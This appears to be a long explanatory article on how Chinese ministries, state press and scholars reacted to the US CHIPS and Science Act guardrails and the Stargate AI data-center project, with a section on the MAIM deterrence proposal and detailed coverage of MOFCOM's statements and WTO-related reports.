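# Chinese reactions to the CHIPS and Science Act and to American AI infrastructure projects

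## The American programs and three ways to read them

The CHIPS and Science Act is a United States law of August 2022 that subsidizes domestic computer chip manufacturing. Stargate is a private company that plans to build very large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump and its founders presented it at the White House in January 2025. China's ministries, state press, research institutes and university scholars have commented on both. They are judging a rival's plans from the outside, and they can see the same factory or data center as help for American workers, a move against Chinese industry, or a bid for a permanent lead in AI.

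### What the two programs pay for

Semiconductor chips go into almost everything electronic, from cars to the computers that companies use to train AI models. The United States had about 36% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2020, according to Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023) in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a Congressional Research Service report. Congress responded by appropriating $52.7 billion. Most of that, $39 billion, goes to grants, loans and loan guarantees for companies that build and equip chip factories in the United States. Congress reserved $2 billion of the $39 billion for mature-node chips, which manufacturers make with older processes for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. The rest includes $11 billion for research and development, $2 billion for the Defense Department, $500 million for the State Department's work with friendly governments,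 and $200 million for training workers.

In addition to the $52.7 billion, the 2022 law created a tax credit of 25% of a company's qualifying investment in chip plants and equipment. Some totals given for the act are much larger, around $280 billion, because they include science spending that Congress authorised without providing the money. Companies that take the subsidies accept the guardrails, conditions that bar them from materially expanding chip production in China for ten years.

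Congress has not appropriated money for Stargate. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced that the project's partners intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately (OpenAI, *Announcing The Stargate Project*, 2025). The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the American software company Oracle and MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Construction had already begun in Texas. Trump's contribution, Fortune (2025) reported, was a promise to issue executive orders to ensure the new data centers would have enough energy.

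Foreign critics object to public and private spending on different grounds. When a government pays a company to put its factory in one country rather than another, competitors abroad can object to the payment itself. World Trade Organization rules limit what governments may subsidise, and a foreign trade ministry can cite the clause it objects to. But SoftBank and Oracle may spend their own money as they please, so a critic of Stargate in Beijing has to object to something else, such as the purpose of the spending, the president's patronage, or the chance that the $500 billion never materialises.

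The two are not entirely separate. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI’s Stargate may be tech’s biggest gamble ever*, notes that the technology companies behind such projects also receive federal, state and local subsidies. Even so, Goldman contrasts Stargate with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, because the government paid for the bomb and private investors are paying for Stargate. It matters a good deal how far a Chinese author accepts this contrast, because a project is easier to see as part of a national plan if the state runs it.

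### Three readings and their tests

On the industrial-policy reading, the United States is supporting its own industry for jobs, supply security and market share. There is plenty of support for this reading in the American record. Sargent and colleagues list the car factories that ran short of chips during the pandemic, the concentration of production in East Asia, where a war or a typhoon could interrupt it, and the high wages of chip workers. A Chinese text counts as evidence of this reading only if its author attributes such aims to Washington and treats any harm to China as a by-product. Complaints about distorted markets or a subsidy race usually belong here, because a South Korean or European official could make them too.

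The containment reading holds that American measures are meant to slow or block China's technological development. To fit this reading, an author has to claim that Washington wants China to fall behind, and should ideally name the instrument, such as a guardrail, an export control or pressure on an ally. Complaining that the United States wants to stay ahead is not enough, since every country with a chip industry would like to be ahead. One rough check is whether the measure would still make sense if China had no chip industry. A grant for a factory in Ohio would, because of the jobs and the supply, but a ban on expanding in China would not.

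The American record also offers support for people in Beijing who see the CHIPS Act as containment. Sargent and colleagues report that, while drafting the law, Congress weighed how to make American and foreign firms less willing to help advance China's capabilities in exchange for market access. They also describe policymakers' concern that China's state-led chip program could undermine the leading position of American firms. However, several pages of the same report cover motives that have little to do with China.

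The breakout reading is that the United States is seeking, through advanced AI, a lead so large that rivals could not recover from it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do), calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it a strategic monopoly. This reading is the most demanding of the three because a Chinese text counts as evidence for it only if it describes advanced AI as the means and a permanent or nearly permanent lead as the goal.

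Most strong language about American ambition fails that test. "Leadership" fails it, and so does "winning the AI race", because the loser of a race can enter the next one. Hegemony (霸权), the Chinese political term for dominance that rests on coercion, also fails. Chinese officials used the word long before anyone planned data centers on this scale, and they apply it to tariffs and naval patrols. Goldman quotes Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who predicted an American lead but did not expect a breakout. Brundage wrote in the week of the launch that Stargate and related efforts could help the United States stay ahead, but that China would have its own superintelligence (AI far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual tasks) no more than a year later, barring something like a war.

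The same text can support more than one reading. OpenAI's announcement, about a page long, mentions hundreds of thousands of American jobs, the re-industrialization of the country, American leadership in AI, national security and AGI. A Chinese commentator could quote a different sentence from it for each reading, though the breakout reading would require more interpretation, since OpenAI presents AGI as a benefit for all of humanity.

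The Chinese press mixed its themes too. The Global Times, a mass-market newspaper under the Party's People's Daily, covered the launch within two days in a report by Ni (2025), *松绑人工智能监管,面临多个现实挑战,特朗普公布5000亿美元AI投资计划* (roughly, "AI regulation loosened, several practical challenges ahead, Trump announces $500 billion AI investment plan"). Ni gave the project's purpose as securing America's leading position in the world. A subheading then quoted Trump on wanting to keep the technology in the United States, which is industrial policy. Further down, a Chinese securities analyst said Trump's technology policy starts with development at home and then moves to sanctions on other countries, which is only a hint of containment. Much of the rest relayed doubts from American media about where SoftBank would find the cash and whether the project would shrink like Foxconn's Wisconsin factory, a $10 billion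 promise in 2017 that fell to $672 million. Nothing in the article amounts to a breakout reading.

An author can also combine the containment and breakout readings. A government that wanted an unassailable lead would have good reason to slow its rivals while it built, so an author can argue that export controls contain China in order to help the United States secure that lead. Such a text is evidence for both readings, but one that mentions only the controls is evidence for containment alone, however angry its tone.

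### Why it matters which reading Beijing holds

A government that sees the American programs as unfair subsidies can bring a trade case, and one that sees them as containment can retaliate in kind or spend more on its own chips. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that a government facing a breakout would do something more drastic. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

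By this reasoning, if one state alone built superintelligence, it might gain power over all the others, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would find either outcome intolerable, so they would sabotage the project, first through covert interference and then, if necessary, through open cyberattacks or physical strikes on data centers. AI projects are fairly easy to damage in these ways. Knowing this, each state would hold back from trying to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore warn against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because it would depend on rivals quietly accepting a permanent disadvantage.

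*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short statement in TIME of the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes American reliance on Taiwan for AI chips as a glaring vulnerability and calls for more domestic design and manufacturing. The strategy therefore pairs a buildup like the CHIPS Act's with a threat of sabotage against bids for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues try to keep the two apart by distinguishing destabilizing AI projects from acceptable uses of AI. The buildup could invite sabotage if Beijing sees it as a bid for dominance, but should not if Beijing sees it as industrial policy.

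The two can look alike because both use compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that AI models run on. A satellite photograph of a building in Texas can't show whether the compute inside serves a customer-service chatbot or an attempt at superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a version of this objection, arguing that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress toward superintelligence and that reliable observation is harder than the proposal accounts for. If that is right, a government would have to rely more on its general idea of what the other side is doing, and a mistaken idea could do real damage.

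Other critics worry about what happens when deterrence comes under strain. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Peace would then depend on the threat of ballistic attack, which is dangerous. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the MAIM argument into three claims that lead to two conclusions. The first claim is about what China will expect to happen to it. Hendrycks and colleagues' assertion that great powers would fear for their survival sounds plausible, but it is a forecast by three authors in the United States. What people in Beijing write may show whether they have that fear, and whether they attach it to Stargate or to chip factories in Arizona.

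### Who speaks for Beijing

Not everything in the Chinese press is the view of the Chinese government, although foreign newspapers have often treated it that way. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) cites a Guardian headline about taking Taiwan by force, which the newspaper attributed to "state media" based on one Global Times editorial. Analysts of Chinese politics avoid this mistake by judging a comment's authority by its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. By that standard, the sources that have commented on American chips and data centers rank roughly as follows, from most to least authoritative.

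| Voice | Whose position it carries | Use as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry statements and legal notices | The ministry's, on behalf of the government | Strongest guide to official policy; a legal notice also has practical effects |
| Party journals | The leadership's in leaders' speeches, otherwise mostly the author's | Strong or weak depending on who signed |
| Global Times editorials | The newspaper's | Mood, domestic pressure, the limits of permitted debate |
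| Signed opinion pieces | The author's | One view that an editor was willing to print |
| State institutes | The researchers', inside a body that answers to the state | Analysis that officials may well read |
| University scholars | The scholar's | Often the fullest reasoning, with the least official weight |

Paul Godwin and Alice Miller detailed the upper part of this hierarchy for the National Defense University's China Strategic Perspectives series. In foreign policy, a statement in the name of the whole government outranks one from the foreign ministry, which outranks a spokesman's answer at a press briefing. In the People's Daily, only editorials and "commentator" articles carry the authority of the Party's Central Committee. Ordinary signed articles do not, nor does most commentary from Xinhua, the state news agency. Godwin and Miller were studying how China warns of war, so they had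 no reason to rank trade measures. By the same logic, a formal notice from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which speaks and acts for Beijing on trade and investment, belongs near the top on those subjects.

Party journals are hard to place in the table. The best known is *Qiushi*, the Party's official theoretical journal. *Occidental Fall* (Czin and Matthias, February 2026) draws on *Qiushi* for a speech by President Xi Jinping, an article by the minister of state security and another by a professor at Peking University. These clearly differ in authority, so who wrote a piece is a better guide to its weight than which journal published it. The ranking in the lower half of the table is even less firm. A state institute can be very close to power, as the Ministry of State Security's in-house think tank is, and some readers would rank its papers above a Global Times editorial. Alice Miller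 considers nothing in the Global Times authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial paper and does not represent the People's Daily.

The lower-ranking sources are still worth reading. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist whom The China Project interviewed, sees quick commentary in such papers as a sign of domestic pressure that the government may be under and is allowing to exist. Scholars have room to explain their reasoning, which ministries seldom do, and Czin and Matthias think scholars' work appears to inform the leadership's view.

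Rank also affects how bluntly people write. In *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, Swaine (2021) compared authoritative, semi-authoritative and non-authoritative sources and found that the language got harsher as the sources became less authoritative. Senior officials would not openly say that American power was declining, while some commentators called the decline inevitable. Czin and Matthias found a similar gap in responses to the Biden administration's competitive measures. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called the American use of export controls and tariffs "hegemonic bullying", which fits the containment reading, while lower-ranking writers saw "hegemonic decay".

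If the same habit holds for AI, talk of an American breakout should appear first among scholars and columnists, and one such statement from a ministry would be as strong as evidence as many of their essays. A ministry's silence is harder to interpret, because officials may not believe in a breakout, or may believe in it and see no advantage in saying so.

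## The commerce ministry's protest against the CHIPS Act, 2022–2023

MOFCOM, the Chinese commerce ministry, protested against the CHIPS Act on 29 July 2022, eleven days before President Joe Biden signed it. Other Chinese bodies joined in during August, and the foreign ministry raised the subject again in March 2023, when the United States published draft rules for the act's guardrails, which limit what companies that take its money may do in China. Chinese officials objected more to these limits than to the $52.7 billion in funding. Whether words like "discriminatory" and "blockade" are fair depends on the technical details of the limits.

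### How the guardrails work

Congress wrote the ten-year ban into the act and left the Commerce Department to work out the limits. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the subsidy program, set them out in the final rule of September 2023, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*.

The ban lasts ten years from the date of an award and binds the recipient and the rest of its corporate group, which generally means firms tied together by at least 80% of stock or voting power. During that time, none of them may enter into a significant transaction that materially expands chip manufacturing in a "foreign country of concern". These countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Each company's agreement with the department defines how large a transaction must be to count as significant. The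 ban does not apply to firms that take no award, but those that claim the act's tax credit face a similar one.

The agreement records the capacity of each plant the company already has in China so that the department can judge whether a plant has materially expanded. A material expansion is an increase of more than 5% over that capacity that comes from adding a production line, a cleanroom (the dust-free hall in which chips are made) or other physical space. Small additions over the ten years are counted together. The September wording mentioned only existing facilities, and some readers had wondered whether new ones were allowed. In December 2023 NIST amended the definition to include building any new chip plant.

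Mature-node chips, which American officials call legacy semiconductors, get easier terms. The category covers processors and other logic chips of the 28-nanometer generation and older. DRAM, a computer's working memory, qualifies if its half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features on the chip) is greater than 18 nanometers. NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, qualifies if it has fewer than 128 layers.

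An existing plant that makes these older chips may add space if the total increase stays below 10%. To expand further or build a new plant for them, the company must show that the plant predominantly serves the local market. NIST set the threshold at 85% of output by value, counting only chips that end up in final products used or consumed in the country. Some companies had argued for 50%, or 70% at most. NIST refused because it feared that American money would indirectly help create a surplus of cheap older chips, which could undercut American producers and leave the military dependent on Chinese supply.

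Companies must tell the department about any planned expansion that might fall under the ban, even if they think an exception applies. The department then has 90 days to reach an initial decision, not counting time spent waiting for information. The company has 14 days to ask the department to reconsider, and the department makes a final decision within 60 days of that request. A company that has gone ahead with a prohibited expansion, or refuses to drop a planned one, owes the government the full award plus interest. The secretary can waive some or all of the debt if the company accepts and keeps to an agreement that reduces the security risk. NIST has ruled out exemptions and special licenses in its published answers to companies' questions.

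A separate ban covers joint research and the licensing of trade secrets or know-how. During the award, a recipient may not knowingly do either with a Chinese company or other "foreign entity of concern" in technologies that the department considers sensitive for national security. The ban exempts patents, work on international standards, ordinary packaging services and existing projects recorded in the agreement. NIST wrote that it intended the ban to be broader than American export controls.

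### A hypothetical memory maker

In a hypothetical example, a foreign memory maker accepts a $1 billion award for a plant in the United States. It already has a factory in China that makes 100,000 wafers (round slices of silicon that are cut into chips) a month. The agreement records this as 1.2 million wafers a year because NIST measures capacity annually.

If the factory makes newer DRAM, below the 18-nanometer line, it can expand by up to 5%, or 60,000 wafers a year (5,000 a month). In the third year the company adds a production line for 3,000 wafers a month, which is allowed. In the seventh year it adds another line of the same size, which brings the factory's growth to 6% and breaks the ban. The company is only 1,000 wafers a month over the limit, but it could have to repay the whole $1 billion.

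The company might instead install better machines in its existing rooms. This is not a material expansion under the wording of the definition, even if output rises by more than 5%, because the company has added no space. NIST's economic analysis of the same rule is not quite consistent with this, since it describes upgrades as permitted if overall capacity does not increase. The company would also have to comply with American export controls, which might prevent it from getting the machines.

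A factory making older memory could expand more, adding nearly 10,000 wafers a month before it had to meet the 85% test. If the company expanded well beyond that and the factory's total output were worth $2 billion a year, at least $1.7 billion of it would have to end up in products used in China. A chip in a phone assembled in Shenzhen but sold in Berlin would not count. The test is demanding because Chinese factories assemble so many electronics for export. Companies also complained to NIST that they often don't know where their chips end up.

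| Hypothetical project in China | Factory makes newer memory | Factory makes mature-node memory |
|---|---|---|
| Added space, to 104,000 wafers a month | Allowed | Allowed |
| Added space, to 108,000 | Banned | Allowed |
| Added space, to 150,000 | Banned | Allowed if it meets the 85% test |
| A second factory | Banned | Allowed if it meets the 85% test |

The company can therefore keep its Chinese factory running, but it can't expand the factory much if it makes modern chips. Some companies told NIST that the 5% limit would in practice freeze a plant's capacity for a decade. NIST kept the limit and estimated that the rule would affect fewer than ten firms, though they are large ones. Transport Topics' *Biden Limits US Funds for China Chipmakers* names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC), Samsung and Intel as companies that expected American incentives and operated in China.

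### The statements of July and August 2022

None of these percentages had been set by the summer of 2022, so Chinese officials were reacting to the ban itself. Their statements would probably have been much the same if the limit had been 10% or 15%.

On 28 July, a day before MOFCOM spoke, foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said that it was up to the United States how to develop itself, but that certain provisions would restrain normal scientific and technological cooperation with China, according to CGTN (2022), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel. Taipei Times' *US Congress passes bill to boost chip production* (2022) reported a blunter response from China's embassy in Washington, which accused the bill's backers of a "cold war mentality".

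In a short statement on 29 July, as given in Xinhua's *US chips bill will disrupt global trade* (2022), MOFCOM called the bill a typical "differentiated" policy of industrial support, with huge subsidies for American chipmakers. It also objected to provisions that restrict companies' normal trade and investment in China, which it expected to distort the global semiconductor supply chain and disrupt trade. It asked the United States to carry out the bill in line with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules and the principles of openness, transparency and non-discrimination.

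The ministry's phrase in Chinese is 差异化产业扶持政策, or "differentiated industrial support policy". The criticism lies in 差异化, "differentiated", which here means that the policy treats some producers better than others. English readers could mistake it for praise of support carefully tailored to each industry. The rest of the phrase, 产业扶持政策, is a neutral term for a policy of supporting an industry, and Chinese governments use it for their own programs. China has a large state-led chip program, so MOFCOM would have had trouble condemning subsidies as such. By objecting to unequal treatment, it could criticize the American program without criticizing China's, at least in its own view.

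The phrase could refer to unequal treatment between chipmakers and other industries, between factories in America and factories abroad, or between companies that stay out of China and companies that expand there. WTO law uses the more exact term "specific" for a subsidy that goes to particular companies or industries, and a government can challenge a specific subsidy that harms its own producers. In the statement that Xinhua reported, MOFCOM did not use that term or name the WTO provision it had in mind.

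On 10 August, the day after Biden signed the act, the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, a state-backed body, and the China Chamber of International Commerce issued a joint statement that came closer to a legal argument. According to Cheng and Ma (2022), in *China condemns 'unfair' US chip bill*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, the two bodies called the act a typical industry-specific subsidy and argued that it did not conform to the WTO's principle of non-discrimination. They added that companies would have to change their global plans because the act singled out particular countries. In a further passage, reported in Asia News Network's *New US chip subsidy bill poses threat to global economy* (2022), they accused the United States of wanting to enhance its advantage in chips and of competing unfairly with China and other "countries of concern".

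They also complained that the broad definition of a country of concern gave American officials almost unlimited discretion. This was a reasonable reading of the law. The final rule a year later confirmed that the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other officials, may designate any country whose conduct is detrimental to American national security or foreign policy.

The same day, Bloomberg asked foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin about the act. The ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022* (2022), records his answer. Wang first deferred to the "competent authorities", presumably MOFCOM, who had already stated China's position. He repeated MOFCOM's points about subsidies and supply chains, and added that the act's "protection measures" had a strong geopolitical undertone and were another example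 of American economic coercion. He ended by promising that no restriction or suppression would hold back China's technological and industrial progress.

One reply to the charge of coercion is that nobody has to apply for the money. NIST made this point in its economic analysis, saying it expected applicants to weigh the costs of the conditions against the benefits. But a memory maker whose main rivals are taking American subsidies can't turn them down as easily as a company with no close competitors. "Coercion" may be too strong a word for this pressure, which falls mostly on companies based in countries that China wants to keep as partners.

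South Korea is the clearest case, since both Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips in China. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi met his South Korean counterpart, Park Jin, in Qingdao on 9 August, the day Biden signed the act. According to Wang Wenbin's account of the meeting, Wang Yi complained of "certain countries" that used trade as a tool, and said China and South Korea should jointly reject such behavior. The two sides committed to WTO rules and non-discrimination. MOFCOM had used nearly the same terms eleven days earlier. It may have preferred to talk about open markets partly because this was more likely to appeal to South Korean officials than talk of American hostility to China.

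At a press conference on 18 August, after the bill had become law, MOFCOM spokesperson Shu Jueting mostly repeated the July statement but was firmer. *China strongly opposes U.S. chips bill*, from the Shanghai news site Shine, reports that she also called the restrictions discriminatory and said China firmly opposed the bill. Global Times' *Chinese ministry says US chip law violates international trade rules* (2022) gives a fuller version, in which she said the restrictions seriously violate market laws and international trade rules. In July the ministry had asked the United States to follow the rules when carrying out the act.

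The China Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar complaint on 17 August, opposing provisions that it said departed from the industry's fair, open and non-discriminatory practices. Its vice chairman, Yu Xiekang, said at a conference the next day that the act was meant to give China's rivals a helping hand, according to Bloomberg's *China Attacks US Chip Handouts While Warning of Market Slowdown* (2022). He also called for more Chinese research on chips and continued cooperation with foreign companies. An unnamed executive at a Chinese chip company took the American program less seriously, telling Cheng and Ma that $52.7 billion was a drop in the bucket compared with the $350 billion to $420 billion that Boston Consulting Group estimated a self-sufficient American supply chain would cost.

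### Subsidies and restrictions

Most of the speakers complained about both the subsidies and the restrictions within a few sentences, but the two complaints have different implications. If Beijing mainly minded the subsidies, it would be objecting to American industrial policy in general, and Washington could satisfy it only by spending less. If it mainly minded the restrictions, Washington could in principle have satisfied it by dropping the guardrails while keeping all the funding.

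MOFCOM's wording suggests that it objected more to the restrictions than to the subsidies. In the Global Times version of Shu's remarks, she described the subsidies and tax incentives only as differentiated support. Her serious charges, of discrimination, rule-breaking and distorted supply chains, were all about the clauses that restrict business in China. Xinhua's English version of the July statement has a similar pattern. This would be weak evidence by itself, because a translator can easily move a clause from one sentence to another, but the foreign ministry's remarks support the same reading. Wang Wenbin said on 10 August that how the United States develops itself is its "own business", much as Zhao had said in July, provided that the approach follows WTO rules and does not create barriers to normal exchanges with China.

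Only the trade organizations argued that the subsidy itself broke the non-discrimination principle, so their objection would have applied even without the guardrails. This is unsurprising, since they represent businesses whose competitors would receive the money.

Of the three readings, the industrial-policy reading fits MOFCOM's 2022 statements best, though not perfectly. The ministry described a government that supports its own chipmakers, and the harms it listed were mainly to supply chains and trade. It also said that the act discriminated against business in China, which makes the harm to China more than a by-product. But the containment reading requires both an instrument and an intent to make China fall behind, and MOFCOM named only the instrument.

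Wang Wenbin's answer on 10 August comes closer to alleging containment. He mentioned geopolitics, coercion and China's "legitimate development interests", and his promise that suppression would fail suggests he thought someone was attempting it. The Global Times went further and wrote in its own voice that the act showed a clear tendency to crack down on China's chip industry. That sentence is a few paragraphs below Shu's remarks in the same article, so a careless reader could easily attribute it to the ministry.

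The American documents partly support both sides. NIST said the guardrails were meant to keep innovation funded by the act from fueling the growth of chip industries in countries of concern. This is a narrower goal than stopping that growth altogether, and a government might reasonably attach such a condition to its own money. NIST predicted little disruption to the revenues of firms already in those countries, but it also expected the ban to encourage companies to build new capacity elsewhere, so MOFCOM was right that the act would steer investment away from China.

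### "Forceful measures when necessary"

MOFCOM ended both statements with a warning. On 29 July it said China would follow the bill's progress and, when necessary, take "strong measures" to safeguard its legitimate rights and interests. On 18 August the English wording was "forceful measures". The change may only reflect different translators' choices, so it shouldn't be read as an escalation.

The rest of the threat was also vague. MOFCOM did not name a measure, a target or a date, and "when necessary" let the ministry decide when to act. Reuters' *China opposes U.S. chip act, to take measures to safeguard rights* (2022) kept the condition in the story but dropped it from the headline, which made the warning sound like a decision. A more cautious interpretation is that MOFCOM was reserving the right to act. It could wait to see how strictly the Commerce Department wrote the rules, and whether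 Samsung, TSMC and others took the money, before doing anything that might frighten foreign investors in China. The formal cases the ministry brought in later years went well beyond this warning.

### The draft rules of March 2023

The Commerce Department announced its draft guardrails on 21 March 2023. In the announcement, NIST presented the program as a way to expand a technological and national security advantage, and also mentioned working with allies to make supply chains more resilient. The next day, South Korea's Yonhap News Agency asked Wang Wenbin about the draft and the prospect that companies would have to return their entire award if they expanded in China.

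Wang referred the agency to the competent authorities for details, as he had in August, but his statement of principle was much harsher. He said the guardrails were "sci-tech blockade measures and protectionist in nature", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on March 22, 2023* (2023). He also accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and coercing allies to "block and contain China" in pursuit of primacy. China had repeatedly made serious démarches, or formal diplomatic complaints. Wang said containment and suppression would only strengthen China's resolve to become self-reliant, and that trying to preserve hegemony at the expense of normal cooperation would backfire.

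This clearly meets the test for the containment reading, because Wang named the instruments and said that their purpose was to contain China. He no longer conceded that America's development was its own business. He did not mention the subsidies, although he may have been alluding to them with "protectionist". Each of his two descriptions matches a part of the draft. The ban on joint research and licensing cuts China off from some technology, and the 85% test is partly meant to protect American producers from cheap competition.

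The harsher tone probably had less to do with the guardrails than with the sweeping export controls the United States had imposed in October 2022 on advanced chips and the machines for making them. Unlike the guardrails, those controls bind companies whether or not they take a subsidy. Wang mentioned export controls and pressure on allies in the same sentence, and he seems to have regarded the draft as part of the same campaign. The difference between the ministries may also matter, because diplomats are freer to talk about hegemony than trade officials, who may have to argue a case at the WTO. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) did eventually adopt such language. Its 2025 *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Discrimination Investigation* accused the United States of "containment and suppression" over a series of chip measures.

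Wang said that China would firmly defend the rights and interests of Chinese companies, but he did not repeat the threat of forceful measures. He then appealed to "all parties" to consider their own long-term interests and work with China to keep supply chains stable. A South Korean reporter had asked the question, so the appeal was probably aimed at Seoul as much as at Washington.

The final rule of September 2023 was somewhat less strict on companies than the draft. NIST dropped a proposal to treat any transaction of $100,000 or more as significant. It stopped counting new equipment as an expansion unless the company also added space, and it narrowed the group of related firms that the expansion ban covers. These changes addressed complaints from the chip industry and made it easier for a foreign company to take an award and keep its Chinese plant up to date. But NIST kept the 5%, 10% and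 85% limits, and the ban still applied to China but not to countries such as Japan, so the final rule was still open to the charge that it discriminated against China.

### The absence of AI

The reported statements by MOFCOM and the trade bodies, and Wang's two answers, do not mention artificial intelligence. *China strongly opposes US chips bill* (Zhong, 2022), a newspaper account of Shu's briefing on 18 August 2022, mentions chips for AI, but only in explaining a different American measure, a new export control on software for designing advanced chips. MOFCOM criticized both measures that day.

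Nothing in these texts, therefore, supports the breakout reading. Wang's references to primacy and hegemony in March 2023 come closest, but he was describing a country that wanted to keep its position, and he did not connect this with AI. The omission in 2022 is weak evidence of what Chinese officials thought of advanced AI, because ChatGPT came out only that November and the act funds ordinary car chips as well as advanced ones. By March 2023 ChatGPT was famous, but Wang still discussed the guardrails in terms of trade, technology and supply chains.

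## The commerce ministry's trade cases and reports, 2023–2026

In 2022 MOFCOM issued warnings without naming a measure or a date, but from 2023 it became more specific. It began publishing an annual report on US compliance with WTO rules, and in September 2025 it opened two investigations, one into American chips and the other into American chip policy. These cases are a better guide than the reports to which parts of the CHIPS Act Beijing was prepared to act against, because the ministry can complain about anything in a report but has to choose a measure and a law to open a case.

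### The annual report on American compliance

The third edition, MOFCOM's *2025年美国履行世贸组织规则义务情况报告* (2025) (roughly, "2025 report on how the United States fulfills its WTO obligations"), came out on 17 October 2025, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025), a weekly trade bulletin from a city government center in Shenzhen. The report covers events up to 15 July 2025. Most of its 112 pages review American tariffs, subsidies, sanctions and other policies in eleven areas. In an opening assessment, the ministry accuses the United States of wrecking the multilateral trading system, bullying other countries, holding double standards on industrial policy and disrupting supply chains.

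The ministry describes this edition as an update of the earlier ones, with added material on the "reciprocal" tariffs that Trump announced in April 2025. The four accusations, including the charge of double standards, are older than the reports. By the ministry's account, China made them at a WTO review of American trade policy in December 2022, four months after Biden signed the CHIPS Act and more than two years before Trump's second term began.

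At that review, thirty-two WTO members sent the United States more than 2,000 written questions, some of them about the CHIPS Act. Like China, the European Union, South Korea and Japan voiced concerns about American trade measures. They had no reason to complain that Washington was holding China back, so their concerns suggest that at least some of the objections were to American industrial policy itself.

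### Double standards

MOFCOM supports the charge of double standards with history. It argues that, from its founding, the United States protected its infant industries with tariffs and subsidies. After the Second World War, when American companies led the world, Washington pressed for international rules on subsidies but continued its own industrial policy. In the ministry's view, the United States now disregards those rules by spending heavily on electric cars, critical minerals, clean energy and chips, while criticizing other governments for reasonable policies.

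MOFCOM is also defending China here against American officials' complaint that Chinese industrial policy produces "overcapacity", or more goods than the market can absorb at a normal price. The ministry answers that there is no agreed way to measure overcapacity and that supply and demand seldom match. The same American fear of a surplus motivated the local-market test in the guardrails.

A charge of hypocrisy is useful to the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) because it requires showing only that Americans criticize others for similar practices, not that American chip subsidies are illegal. But China is open to the same charge because it subsidizes chips too, and MOFCOM again falls back on the charge of discrimination, as it did in 2022.

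The ministry gives the chip tax credit one sentence in this chapter. In July 2025 Trump's budget law, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", raised the credit for companies that build chip plants in the United States from 25% to 35%. The grants come from a fixed sum, but the credit grows with the amount companies invest, so the increase could be worth a great deal. The ministry describes it as a further increase in support, in a paragraph about America's long history of protection. It doesn't say that the increase breaks any rule or harms China, so the objection belongs to the industrial-policy reading. The change came shortly before the ministry's cutoff date, which may explain why the report's main pages on semiconductors still mention only the 25% credit.

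MOFCOM criticizes the guardrails more harshly, under the heading 胁迫企业选边站队, "coercing companies to take sides". In 2022 the foreign ministry had used the word "coercion", but MOFCOM had not. After summarizing the ten-year ban, MOFCOM adds that the United States also uses export controls and limits on outbound investment to 遏制 (check or contain) other countries' industries. Chinese writers use the same verb for the American policy of containing the Soviet Union. The passage meets the test for the containment reading because it names both instruments and a purpose, but MOFCOM explicitly attributes that purpose only to the export controls and investment limits, not to the guardrails.

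MOFCOM makes a small mistake in this chapter when it describes the ban as covering transactions with "foreign entities of concern", which implies that a company needs a Chinese partner to break it. A foreign company can also break the ban by expanding its own plant in China. The ministry describes the ban correctly in its later pages on semiconductors.

MOFCOM quotes Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, as evidence of American aims. Raimondo wanted the United States to become the only country where every company that makes leading-edge chips has major research and high-volume production. This would mean hosting every leading company, including those from Taiwan and South Korea, but they would be free to keep their factories elsewhere, so it is not a plan to monopolize advanced chips. Raimondo also hoped that by 2030 the country would design and make the world's most advanced chips on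 its own soil, a goal that calls for leadership but not for a lead from which rivals could never recover.

### The pages on semiconductors

MOFCOM covers chip subsidies in detail on pages 38 and 39, in a much flatter tone. It notes that by March 2025 the Commerce Department had announced $32.54 billion in grants to 32 companies for 48 projects, and up to $5.85 billion in loans. The department pays the money as reimbursement when a project reaches an agreed stage. The ministry also lists more than $5 billion for research and up to $3 billion for Intel under the Secure Enclave program. It again quotes Raimondo, who told an Intel event that the United States would need a second CHIPS Act to lead the world.

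MOFCOM concludes that the subsidies are meant to raise American manufacturing capacity and market leadership, that they interfere improperly in normal trade relations, and that they harm the legitimate interests of WTO members. The ministry bases its strongest claim, that the guardrails serve geopolitical ends and turn global value chains into a weapon, on a 2023 article about the act by the business scholars Yadong Luo and Ari Van Assche in the *Journal of International Business Studies*.

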